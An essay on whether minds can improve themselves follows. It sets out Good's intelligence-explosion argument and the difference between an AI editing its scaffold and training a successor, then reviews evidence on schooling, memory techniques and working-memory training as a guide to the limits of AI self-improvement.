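# How Far Can a Mind Improve Itself? Evidence from Human Cognitive Enhancement and What It Suggests for AI

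## What it means for a mind to improve itself

Cognitive enhancement is the attempt to raise a person's ability to think, learn or remember. People have tried schooling, mental exercises, stimulant drugs, weak electric currents through the scalp, and tools from the abacus to the smartphone. In healthy adults the gains have mostly been modest, or have stayed close to whatever the person practised. Yet people together can now do things that their ancestors could not have attempted, such as curing infections, flying and talking across oceans. Seen from 1517, the civilisation of 2017 has something like magic, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI.)

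Individual minds have changed far less than that. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes the two, calling an individual's cognitive capacity "intelligence" and the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology, "techne". People disagree about what, if anything, the gap between them implies for machines that work on improving themselves.

### Good's argument

The idea of such a machine goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

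A series of machines, each designing a better one, can improve at every step and still not grow without limit. The argument for unlimited growth relies on the premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligence, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named the proportionality thesis. If it holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale makes such a ratio meaningful. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then be about 21%, even if the series never ended.

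Chalmers also suggested that the chain could start with what he called an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to create greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds but does not obviously qualify, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. A learning program probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

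Good's wording leaves open whether a machine improves itself or builds a better one. He writes in his abstract that later machines would "all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", which suggests a line of separate machines. But a machine able to design a better one might also rebuild itself, and Chalmers wrote of a capacity "to improve itself or to design further systems". Later writers disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and objects to stretching the phrase to cover all automation of AI research. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, labels building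 other, better AIs "easy" and rebuilding oneself, with memories and goals intact, "hard". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, read Good as describing a feedback process in technology that need not involve any program rewriting its own code. That is probably the fairer reading of Good, but a machine might still improve by rebuilding itself.

### The parts of an AI model

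A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces from the text it is given. During training, a program runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. Ordinary use afterwards does not change the weights. The scaffold, or harness, surrounds the model and turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count everything that does this as scaffold: the standing instructions, the tools, the stored memories, and the code that decides when to call the model and when to stop.

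Changing either part can improve performance. The scaffold is readable text and code, so an agent can edit it directly, while changing the weights requires more training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes scaffold edits as a faster loop and weight updates as a slower one. Some of what is called self-improvement changes neither part. When a model drafts an answer and then revises it, the answer gets better, but the model starts the next task no more capable than before. Edits to the scaffold, by contrast, can accumulate indefinitely, as Chen and colleagues point out.

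### Self-modification and successor-building

Self-modification is when a system changes its own working parts and carries on as the changed system. Successor-building is when a system helps make a separate system, which somebody can test before it replaces the old one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same system carries on, whether anyone can try the new version before giving up the old one, and whether anyone can undo the change.

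| Change | Does the same system carry on? | Can anyone try the new version first? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes a stimulant | Yes | No, the person taking it is the trial | Usually, by waiting for it to wear off |
| A person takes a course of study | Yes | Only in part, a few lessons at a time | Not at will |
| Parents raise a child | No | Yes, in the years before the child takes over adult work | No |
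| Scholars found a university | No | Yes, older schools stay open beside it | Yes, by closing it |
| A model edits its scaffold | Yes | Yes, on a copy | Yes, if the old files survive |
| A model helps train the next model | No | Yes, while the old model stays in service | Yes, by going back to the old weights |

Someone who wonders whether a drug or a degree will help has no spare self to send ahead. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, observes that humans rely on imagining the consequences and on partial trials in the world, whereas artificial systems that allow copying can sometimes test a change in isolation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes how strange this would be for a person. To copy a self, tinker with each copy in a different way and keep only a few would be an affront to its integrity. With a chatbot it is easy, because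 the chatbot amounts to a transcript plus a program. An AI system that edits its scaffold can therefore have the continuity of self-modification together with the trial run and the line of retreat that people mostly get by building something separate. (The retreat has its limits. Old files bring back the old system, but they do not reverse whatever the new one did in the meantime.)

The boundary between the two routes is sometimes blurry. Suppose a model writes the exercises for a further round of training on its own weights, while engineers start the run and judge the result. For Koch, whether this is self-modification depends on what counts as the system. Outsiders alter the weights, but the weights and the training machinery together might count as modifying themselves. Including the machinery in the system does not make the weights any more self-modifying. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting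 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Human cases can be ambiguous too, since a university is a new entity distinct from its founders, yet a society that founds one has changed its own working parts.

An even harder case is an agent that edits a copy of itself, tests the copy, switches over to it and deletes the original. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) holds that some structure must stay unchanged for the result to count as a modification of the same system. For language models, a workable rule is to treat the weights as that structure. Under this rule, putting the same weights in a new scaffold modifies the system, a fresh training run produces a successor, and further training of the old weights falls somewhere in between.

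*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act on, finds "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. This would remove much of the distinction between improving oneself and building a successor. The finding seems right about trust, since in both cases the present agent depends on a future one, but it does not address the practical question of whether an old version still exists to fall back on.

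### When improvement is recursive

Neither route has to feed on itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here X is whatever changes in round k, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A laboratory could repeat this loop for years with the same improver and get a better model each time. Improvement is recursive when the improver also gets better, so that each gain makes the next one larger or easier to find. For example, a pupil who learns ten French words a day by the same method improves steadily, while one who learns to read can then learn other things faster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this criterion to Yudkowsky, who held that self-improvement had to expand the capacity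 to improve, not just performance on tasks.

Few people use the term so strictly. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, and others only for feedback that is strong enough. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the subject's vocabulary from Good onward and finds that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. Even when self-improvement is recursive in the strict sense, progress slows if the remaining problems get harder faster than the improver gets better.

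### Four meanings of "smarter"

A person or a machine can become "smarter" in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The first is general cognitive ability, which is what different mental tests measure in common. People who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes and on remembering digits, and psychologists call the shared part g. Chalmers reports that belief in g is widespread, though one critic regards it as a statistical artefact. The second is a particular skill. A woman who practises multiplying four-digit numbers in her head will get fast at it but may be no better at anything else. The third is performance with a tool. With a calculator, she can multiply faster than anyone can mentally, but only while the calculator works. The fourth is what a group can achieve. An engineering firm may design a bridge that no one in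 it could design alone.

The same ambiguity affects AI. A better test result may come from new weights, a better scaffold or a thousand copies working on one job, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Good's argument does not require general ability. Chalmers restates it for any capacity that increases along with the ability to create systems that have it, and suggests programming as a candidate. Whether other abilities would improve along with programming is a separate question. They might well be correlated in people, but that correlation need not hold in machines.

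### Measuring a gain

IQ tests estimate general cognitive ability by comparing a person with others. Test makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. The scale has no natural zero, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, and a machine has no obvious place on it.

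Studies use different tests, so researchers compare their results using an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Suppose people who take a memory course average 103 on an IQ test afterwards, and similar people who don't take it average 100. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the effect size is (103 − 100) / 15 = 0.2. Multiplying an effect size by 15 converts it back to IQ points. An effect size of 0.4 is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, enough to move an average person above about 66% of the population. This conversion assumes that the study drew on an ordinary cross-section of people. If it recruited students whose scores had a standard deviation of only 10, an effect size of 0.2 would be worth 2 points.

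The conversion also assumes that the test measures general ability, which it often does not. Near transfer is a gain on a task like the one practised, as when someone who trains on strings of digits improves on strings of letters. Far transfer is a gain on a task unlike the one practised, such as reading comprehension or solving unfamiliar puzzles. Only far transfer, preferably on several different tests, gives much reason to think general ability has risen.

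The comparison group matters as much as the test. If the trained group spends ten weeks with enthusiastic instructors while the others stay at home, the trained people may expect to do better and try harder on the test. An active control group does an equally engaging activity, so that both groups have similar expectations and make a similar effort. Any remaining difference between them is then more likely to be an effect of the training.

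Where people start also matters. Coffee can bring a sleep-deprived driver back to near-normal alertness, but that doesn't prove it would lift a rested driver above normal. Bringing an impaired or deprived mind up to its usual level is deficit repair, and an intervention may have a large effect of this kind even if it does nothing for healthy, well-taught adults. Similarly, a big gain from editing an AI agent's clumsy scaffold might be mostly repair.

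### The inference from human limits to machine limits

The argument for applying this evidence to AI is that intelligent beings with strong motives have long tried to raise their own general ability, and their gains within one lifetime have been modest or narrow. A machine of equal intelligence would therefore also make modest or narrow gains when it tried to improve itself. The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang have both reached sceptical conclusions through related arguments. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries quotes Chiang's view that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisations, not individuals.

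Inferring the limits of machine self-improvement from those of people assumes that the same obstacles hold back both. Some of these obstacles seem peculiar to brains. Koch points out that people can describe their goals and strategies fairly well but have little access to the brain processes underneath, and that a person with a complete wiring diagram of their own brain still could not change a particular synapse. Engineers can read and alter a model's weights, though that does not mean the model can do so itself, or that anyone knows which alteration would help. Other obstacles may lie in the task. Perhaps any mind that already works well is hard to improve, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. In that case the inference would hold, and copying and editing would only bring machines to the same limit sooner.

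The conclusion may also hold for only one of the two routes. A person taking a drug or a course is a reasonable, if imperfect, model for an AI that modifies itself. Teaching, toolmaking and founding institutions are closer parallels for an AI that helps build a separate successor. Humans have achieved enormous growth through these activities, though it took centuries and a great many people.

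## Natural experiments on schooling

People who stay in school longer score much higher on IQ tests. In cohorts from Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa, adults who had completed a set level of schooling scored 9 to 16 points above those who had not, according to *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood*. This is poor evidence that schooling raises IQ, because children who already score well tend to stay on. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom took an intelligence test at 11. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the years of education they went on to complete, where 1 would be a perfect match. A child's family, health or persistence might also affect both schooling and test scores.

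Education and intelligence probably affect each other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses inherited genetic variants as stand-ins for each and finds effects of similar size in both directions. It estimates that a year of schooling raises intelligence by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points.

### Three ways around the selection problem

Researchers are not going to make children leave school at random ages to measure the effect on their IQ. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) reviewed studies using three designs that researchers have used to try to estimate this effect without such an experiment.

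One design compares adults who had similar test scores as children but got different amounts of education. It covers everyone from people who left school early to graduates, but a childhood test measures ability imperfectly, and people who choose more education may differ in ways the test missed.

Another natural experiment uses changes in the law. When a government raises the school-leaving age, some pupils have to stay only because they were born a little later, or in a different district, than others who could leave. Ability doesn't determine which pupils have to stay, so if they score higher on cognitive tests as adults, the extra schooling is a likely cause.

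The last design relies on the birthday cutoff for starting school. Two children born a week apart, on either side of the cutoff, are nearly the same age but differ by a year of schooling. Researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each school year, extend that trend across the cutoff, and attribute any remaining jump to schooling. The best-known example, by Cahan and Cohen in 1989, covered more than 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12. A year of schooling raised scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did.

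### Norway's two extra years

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, which kept pupils in class until about 16. Municipalities made the change in different years, and the military later tested almost every young man at about 19. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, combined these records for 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

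For each year, they compared the change in average IQ in the municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change in those that had not. This removes fixed differences between places, as well as nationwide trends such as the rise in test scores from one birth cohort to the next. The reform raised average IQ by 0.60 points. That sounds tiny, but most boys were already staying beyond the old minimum, so the reform added only 0.16 years of schooling on average, as if one boy in six had stayed for one more year. If the whole gain came from the added schooling, then the effect of a year is

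0.603 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

An ordinary comparison of the same men, adjusted only for municipality and birth year, gives 5.1 points per year of schooling. This is higher than 3.7, as one would expect if abler boys stayed in school longer. However, the 95% confidence interval around 3.7 runs from roughly 1.9 to 5.5, so the study cannot establish how much of the ordinary association is due to selection.

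Brinch and Galloway also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later than it did, and found no significant effect. They found no sign that families had moved to get into or out of the new system. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 2.4 and 4.7 points per year.

The division that gives 3.7 is the weak point, because the reform also replaced a mixture of academic schools and short vocational courses with one standard academic curriculum. Some boys who would have stayed in school anyway therefore got different lessons. If those lessons raised their scores, 3.7 is too high for the effect of time in school alone, though the 0.60 points would still be a real effect of the reform as a whole.

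### The pooled estimates

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis combined 142 effect sizes from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. It found a gain from an extra year of education in all three study designs.

| Design | Datasets | IQ points per extra year | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for an earlier test score | 10 | 1.2 | 63 |
| Change in schooling law | 12 | 2.1 | 48 |
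| School-entry cutoff | 20 | 5.2 | 10 |

The average across all the studies is 3.4 points, but it depends on how many studies of each kind exist, so the range of about 1 to 5 is more informative. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob checked in four ways whether researchers had published only their successes, and found little sign of it. Among the reform studies, the unpublished results were larger than the published ones. A statistical correction for missing studies lowered the three estimates to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2.

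The cutoff figure is so high partly because many of the tests covered things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. Those tests supplied 38 of the 86 effect sizes and showed a gain of 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the rest. The cutoff studies also test children soon after the extra year of school, and they assume that the trend with age continues smoothly past the cutoff, which is hard to check. *Assigned vs. observed relative age*, a 2026 study of early school entry, made a related comparison and found third graders ahead of second graders on every cognitive measure. Adults often decide which children start early, so selection could explain some of the difference.

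The other two designs, which control for an earlier test score or study schooling reforms, give more similar estimates than they first appear to. Studies that control for an earlier score tested people again 53 years later on average, and the gain was smaller the older people were at that second test. At age 18, the fitted estimate is about 2.2 points per year of schooling, close to the average for the reforms. But the reform average applies to pupils who would otherwise have left school at the legal minimum age, and an extra year might raise other people's scores by more or less.

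The lowest estimate may still be too high. If two teenagers got the same score at age 10 and only one goes to university, that one was probably somewhat abler than the score suggested, since test scores contain error and able teenagers are more likely to go. An analysis that treats the childhood score as exact will attribute this earlier advantage to university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this using 6,766 people from a British cohort that was also in the meta-analysis. The estimate for a year of higher education fell from 0.87 points to 0.42. The adult measure was a short numeracy test rather than a full IQ test, and this is one dataset out of ten, but the same bias should affect the others. Half a point per year therefore seems a better guess than one point for higher education.

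### General ability or separate skills

A pupil could gain several IQ points by learning more words and better ways of remembering, without any change in general cognitive ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether this happens, because nearly all the studies they pooled reported scores on individual tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary used the Scots' scores on ten varied tests, taken at about age 70, to examine whether education raises general ability or only specific skills. If it raises general ability, scores should rise on every test in proportion to how closely that test is tied to general ability, so a test with twice as strong a tie should show twice the gain. The researchers fitted three models to the scores, all allowing for intelligence at 11. In the first, education acted only through general ability. In the second, it also had direct effects on some tests. The third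 model, in which education had only direct effects, fitted best.

Education was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on the test of remembering stories. The other three all involved holding and rearranging items in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. Ritchie and colleagues also cite two other studies. An earlier study of the same people found no link between education and reaction time. In a study of American schoolchildren, better schools raised scores in mathematics and English but not in reasoning, working memory or processing speed.

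This is decent but not decisive evidence against a general effect. All three models fitted the data about equally well by the usual measures, and the third was preferred on a comparison that balances fit against complexity. The researchers had only one test from childhood, so they could not properly measure change in general ability. Nearly sixty years of work and ageing had also passed, so an early general gain might have faded.

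However, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied a version of the cutoff design to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found gains in working memory and in reasoning with unfamiliar material, as well as in acquired knowledge. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, which uses school-leaving laws in several countries, reports that education also improves people's ability to find their way around, which schools rarely teach. Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, suggest that such gains could arise because knowledge gives people better strategies for remembering and reasoning, or because school demands more of these abilities than work or unemployment would.

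Schooling seems to improve a fairly broad set of skills. Even in the Scottish study, the tests linked to education included puzzles with abstract patterns and blocks, which few schools teach. The remaining disagreement is over whether schooling also improves a single underlying ability. Far transfer from practising one task is a separate and more demanding test of the same idea.

### How long the gains last

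Many programmes for young children raise IQ for a few years, but most of the gain then fades. The gains from ordinary schooling seem to last longer. In the reform studies, people tested around age 70 showed gains no smaller than those of people tested at 18. In the studies that control for an earlier score, the gain shrinks from about 2.2 points per year of education at age 18 to 0.5 at 83, but it remains detectable. Britain raised its school leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and the people affected did better on tests of memory and mental control at about 70. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that education may lead to more complex jobs, which help sustain the gains.

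Any lasting effect of extra schooling has not shown up in scans of brain structure. In 1972 Britain raised the school leaving age again, to 16. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used scans of more than 30,000 volunteers, taken about 46 years later. Most estimates relied on the roughly 5,000 people born closest to the cutoff date. The extra year had no detectable effect on brain size, the thickness or area of the brain's surface, or any of the regions they examined. Longer schooling did correlate with a larger surface area in the same people, but this again looks like selection.

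The result does not contradict the lasting gains on tests. The law changed the length of schooling for only about 10% of these volunteers, which makes any effect harder to find. An early change in the brain might also have reversed, or left traces too small for a scanner to detect. Still, the result is some evidence that a year of school does not cause lasting brain differences visible on a scan.

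The same reform may have reduced dementia. In *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found that people born just after the cutoff were 0.2 percentage points less likely to have a diagnosis by the end of 2022, when the first of them were 65. The rate among those born earlier was about 0.5%. Among people who left school by 18, one extra year was estimated to lower the rate by 0.88 points, which is impossible because the starting rate was only 0.61%. The researchers acknowledge this, and trust the direction of the effect but not its size.

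A study of a Swedish reform, with over 1.3 million people, found no effect on dementia. Barcellos and colleagues point out that the Swedish reform barely changed people's incomes, whereas the British one raised incomes and seems to have reduced strokes and heart attacks. So any protection against dementia may come more from better jobs and health than from what pupils learned in class.

### Adding up the years

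The studies do not justify multiplying the gain from one year of schooling by the total number of years. At 5 points a year, twenty years of education would add 100 points and give an average person an IQ of 200, which does not happen.

The 5-point figure is the lead that children of about 10 have over similar children in the school year below, who get the same year of lessons twelve months later. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that had checked whether this lead lasts into adulthood, so it may mostly reflect having had the lessons earlier. They also knew of no rigorous natural experiment that had tested whether the effects of successive years add up.

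Returns to schooling appear to diminish. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with two years of higher education scored more than a point above what a constant gain per year would predict, as if most of the gain came from the early years. Kremen and colleagues' *Influence of young adult cognitive ability and additional education on later-life cognition* (2019) followed 1,009 men to between the ages of 56 and 66 and found that further education explained little of the difference in their later ability after adjusting for ability at about 20. The score at 20 would already include any benefit of earlier schooling, so this is evidence only about education after that age.

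The gains from each extra year of schooling probably diminish, but nobody knows how fast. The three pooled estimates fall from 5 points for an early year to 2 for a later one and 1 for a year at university, but the designs behind them also differ in their tests, their assumptions and the age at which people took the tests. Among the reform studies, which are more alike, a year added in late adolescence raised scores about as much as one added in childhood, though these estimates are imprecise.

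### Who supplies the extra year

Schooling durably raises test scores, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call it the most consistent way yet found to do so. But pupils do not build or run the schooling that improves their scores. In Norway, each municipality had to submit a plan to a national committee, which then paid for new schools. Teachers taught a curriculum that others had written to teenagers who had to attend by law. The natural experiments are convincing because the pupils did not choose the extra year.

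The choice to go on to higher education is the closest these studies come to people deciding to improve themselves. The evidence is weakest for higher education, and the corrected gain there is only about 0.4 points a year. For the process to be recursive, a pupil's gain would also have to improve the school, or whatever else produces the next gain. None of these studies measures whether this happens, and pupils who benefit from a better school have usually left before they are able to improve it.

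## Training trials and case studies of extreme practice

Practising a mental skill is a closer parallel than schooling to a mind that improves itself. Adults who practise usually choose what they work on, and a few have invented their own methods, whereas pupils rarely choose their lessons. Practice is also well suited to randomised trials.

### A student who learned to remember 80 digits

Most people can repeat back about seven random digits. In the late 1970s the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson hired an undergraduate to find out whether practice could raise that number. The research reports call him S.F., and Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* identifies him as Steve Faloon. His memory and intelligence were average for a college student. An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got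 it right and one digit shorter if he got it wrong.

S.F. practiced recalling strings of digits for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that his span had reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) later reported a span of just over 80 digits, four times the longest in the earlier literature.

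For the first four days S.F. repeated the sounds of the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his digit span jumped, and he mentioned for the first time that he was turning groups of digits into running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

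Some groups of digits, such as 896, cannot be running times, because no time has 96 seconds. After about 60 days S.F. began to treat these as ages, so 896 became a very old man aged 89.6. He also remembered 1943 as a date near the end of the Second World War. After 100 sessions he had a code for 95% of the groups he heard. About two thirds of these were coded as running times and a quarter as ages.

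The code explains only part of S.F.'s span of 80 digits. If he could hold seven items and each was a four-digit time, he would have managed 28 digits. He also arranged the groups in a hierarchy, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, and used it to find each group in long-term memory. At the start of training he could remember almost nothing of a session afterwards, but by the end he could recall more than 90% of the digits from the whole hour. The digits had evidently gone into long-term memory, so his short-term memory need not have grown.

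A test with letters supports this interpretation. After all his practice with digits, S.F.'s span for random consonants was still about seven. He had no meaningful letter groups comparable to the running times he used for digits, so he would have needed to build a new code almost from scratch.

S.F. does not seem to have been an anomaly. In 1929 two students learned to recall 14 digits after about 50 hours of practice, and their early progress closely matched his. A later study, *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, trained two people with average spans to use a ready-made code of historical dates or concrete nouns and a way of storing the results in order. They learned to recall strings of 80 to 90 digits. The method seems to matter more than the hours of practice. Another volunteer in Chase and Ericsson's laboratory did about as well as S.F. for four days, but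 never found a code, barely improved and quit after a couple of weeks.

S.F.'s progress was recursive in a limited way, because each refinement of his code made further gains possible. Chase and Ericsson's *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* reports no sign that his span was levelling off after 18 months, when it was 70. But his method only involved digits, and nothing in the reports suggests that he became better at learning in general or at inventing codes for other material.

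### Teaching the method of loci

Memory athletes, who compete at memorising packs of cards and lists of words, mostly use a more general technique called the method of loci. A person chooses a familiar route, such as the walk to a shop, and imagines each item at a different landmark along it. The person then recalls the items in order by mentally retracing the route. Greek and Roman orators used the method to learn speeches.

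Goldman's *Memorization tool bulks up brain’s internal connections, scientists say* describes a 2017 study in which Martin Dresler, Boris Konrad and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could learn the method of loci. They gave 17 memory athletes a list of 72 words. Twenty minutes later the athletes recalled nearly 71 on average, while untrained people recalled about 40. The researchers then divided 51 other people with no such training into three groups. For six weeks, one group practised the method of loci online every day, another did working-memory exercises, and the third did no training.

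Afterwards, the people who had learned the method of loci could recall almost as many words as the athletes, and they did about as well with a new list four months later. Neither of the other groups, including the working-memory group that served as an active control, made comparable gains. With only about 17 people in each group, the study cannot measure the benefit precisely, but a rise from around 40 words to nearly 70 is hard to attribute to chance or enthusiasm.

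Other experiments also find a large benefit, though many of them are weak. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) pooled trials in adults and estimated an effect size of 0.88 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.25) on immediate recall of a list in order, compared with simple repetition. Ondřej rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low, mainly because many of the study designs were open to bias. The effect does not convert into IQ points, because the studies measured recall of the kind of list that the method of loci is designed to help with.

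The method of loci is much less specialised than S.F.'s code, since it works for words, speeches, dates and cards, but it helps only when someone decides to memorise something. Memory athletes told researchers that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else. *Mental-Imagery-Based Mnemonic Training* (Luan, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 80 young people. A course in memory techniques based on mental images improved performance on long-term memory tasks but had no detectable effect on working memory, arithmetic, spatial ability or solving unfamiliar problems.

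In Dresler's study, the resting brain activity of people who learned the method also became more like that of the athletes, which might suggest a deeper change in the brain. However, *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans* (Zheng, Boogaart and colleagues, 2025) found that memory training changed the networks people used during the task but not the structure of their brains. New habits of thought would be enough to produce that pattern.

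### Working-memory training and fluid intelligence

Working memory is the system that holds information in mind while a person uses it, as when adding up a bill without paper. It seemed more promising to train than memory for lists, because so much other thinking depends on it. People with good working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. Exercises that improved working memory might therefore raise fluid intelligence too.

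In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that young adults scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence after practising a task called dual n-back for a few weeks. Participants followed a stream of sounds and a stream of positions on a screen at the same time, and responded whenever the current item in either stream matched the one n steps earlier. The program made the task harder as they improved. The results suggested that a few hours of training could raise intelligence, which school does only slowly, over years.

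The study was small. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024), which reviews it along with later trials, lists trained groups of 11, 8 and 7 people, who trained for between five and eight hours. The review rates the results at high risk of bias because the researchers did not assign participants to groups at random.

Attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. In 2012 Chooi and Thompson trained groups of 15 and 16 people and concluded that the exercises did not improve intelligence in healthy young adults. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people about 13 hours of training, far more than anyone in the 2008 groups had done, and found no improvement in either. Colom and colleagues (2013) found gains on some individual tests but not in fluid intelligence as measured by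 the tests together.

No single failed replication is conclusive, because the replications were small too. With 20 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations, or 9 IQ points. A trial of that size could easily miss a real gain of 3 points, or find one that does not exist.

Rodas and colleagues pooled results from trials of computerised training in healthy young and middle-aged adults. They separated tests that closely resembled the training task from other tests of working memory.

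| What the test measured | Comparisons | People | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task very similar to the trained one | 18 | 1,521 | 1.14 (0.64 to 1.63) |
| Working memory, with a different kind of task | 52 | 3,737 | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.27) |
| Fluid intelligence | 33 | 2,729 | 0.007 (−0.105 to 0.118) |

The estimated gain in fluid intelligence is 0.1 IQ points, with an interval from about −1.6 to +1.8. Trials that improved working memory more did not improve fluid intelligence more. Longer programmes did not produce larger gains in working memory, but nearly all of them had between 6 and 48 sessions, so this result provides little evidence about training on the scale of S.F.'s.

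The result does not rule out a very small benefit. Rodas and colleagues point out that working memory explains only part of the difference between people in fluid intelligence. If half of any gain in working memory carried over to fluid intelligence, the gain of 0.18 would become 0.09, or about 1.4 IQ points, which is still inside the interval. The trials do exclude a benefit large enough to justify the excitement of 2008.

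Researchers have argued for years about how much the choice of control group matters. In 2015 Au and colleagues pooled trials of n-back training and found that it raised fluid intelligence. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme reanalysed the data and objected that the analysis had ignored differences between the groups before training and included passive controls, who did no training. A larger review by Melby-Lervåg and others found smaller gains against active controls than against passive ones. Au and colleagues later compared the two kinds of control and found little difference between them. Rodas and colleagues found no difference for working memory, where the effect size was 0.19 against either kind of control.

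This dispute hardly affects the conclusion about fluid intelligence. Rodas and colleagues included trials with passive controls, which may exaggerate the benefit of training, and still estimated an effect of almost exactly zero. If those trials do exaggerate the benefit, the true effect is no larger.

Some other reviews give higher figures for working memory. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses and found an effect size of 0.335. That figure covers mindfulness, exercise and video games as well as memory exercises, and no type of training did significantly better than another. The meta-analyses may also have counted some tests that resembled the training, which inflates the apparent benefit. Syed and colleagues doubt that an effect of this size makes much difference in everyday life.

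Much longer training seems to give the same pattern. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, people got better at working-memory tasks but did not improve in broad measures of either reasoning-based or knowledge-based intelligence. On individual tests of knowledge, the changes in the trained group ranged from a loss of 0.33 standard deviations to a gain of 0.21, so a researcher who had used only the most favourable test could have reported far transfer.

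Working memory training has shown limited benefits in older adults, who might have more to gain because working memory declines with age. In a review of trials in healthy older people, Teixeira-Santos and co-authors found small improvements in working memory but none in reasoning, except in studies that used one particular test. In this review too, the kind of control group made no difference. *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* reports a more recent trial in which 12 sessions of n-back training produced no transfer in either age group, and the older adults did not clearly improve even at n-back.

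### Dementia and the ACTIVE trial

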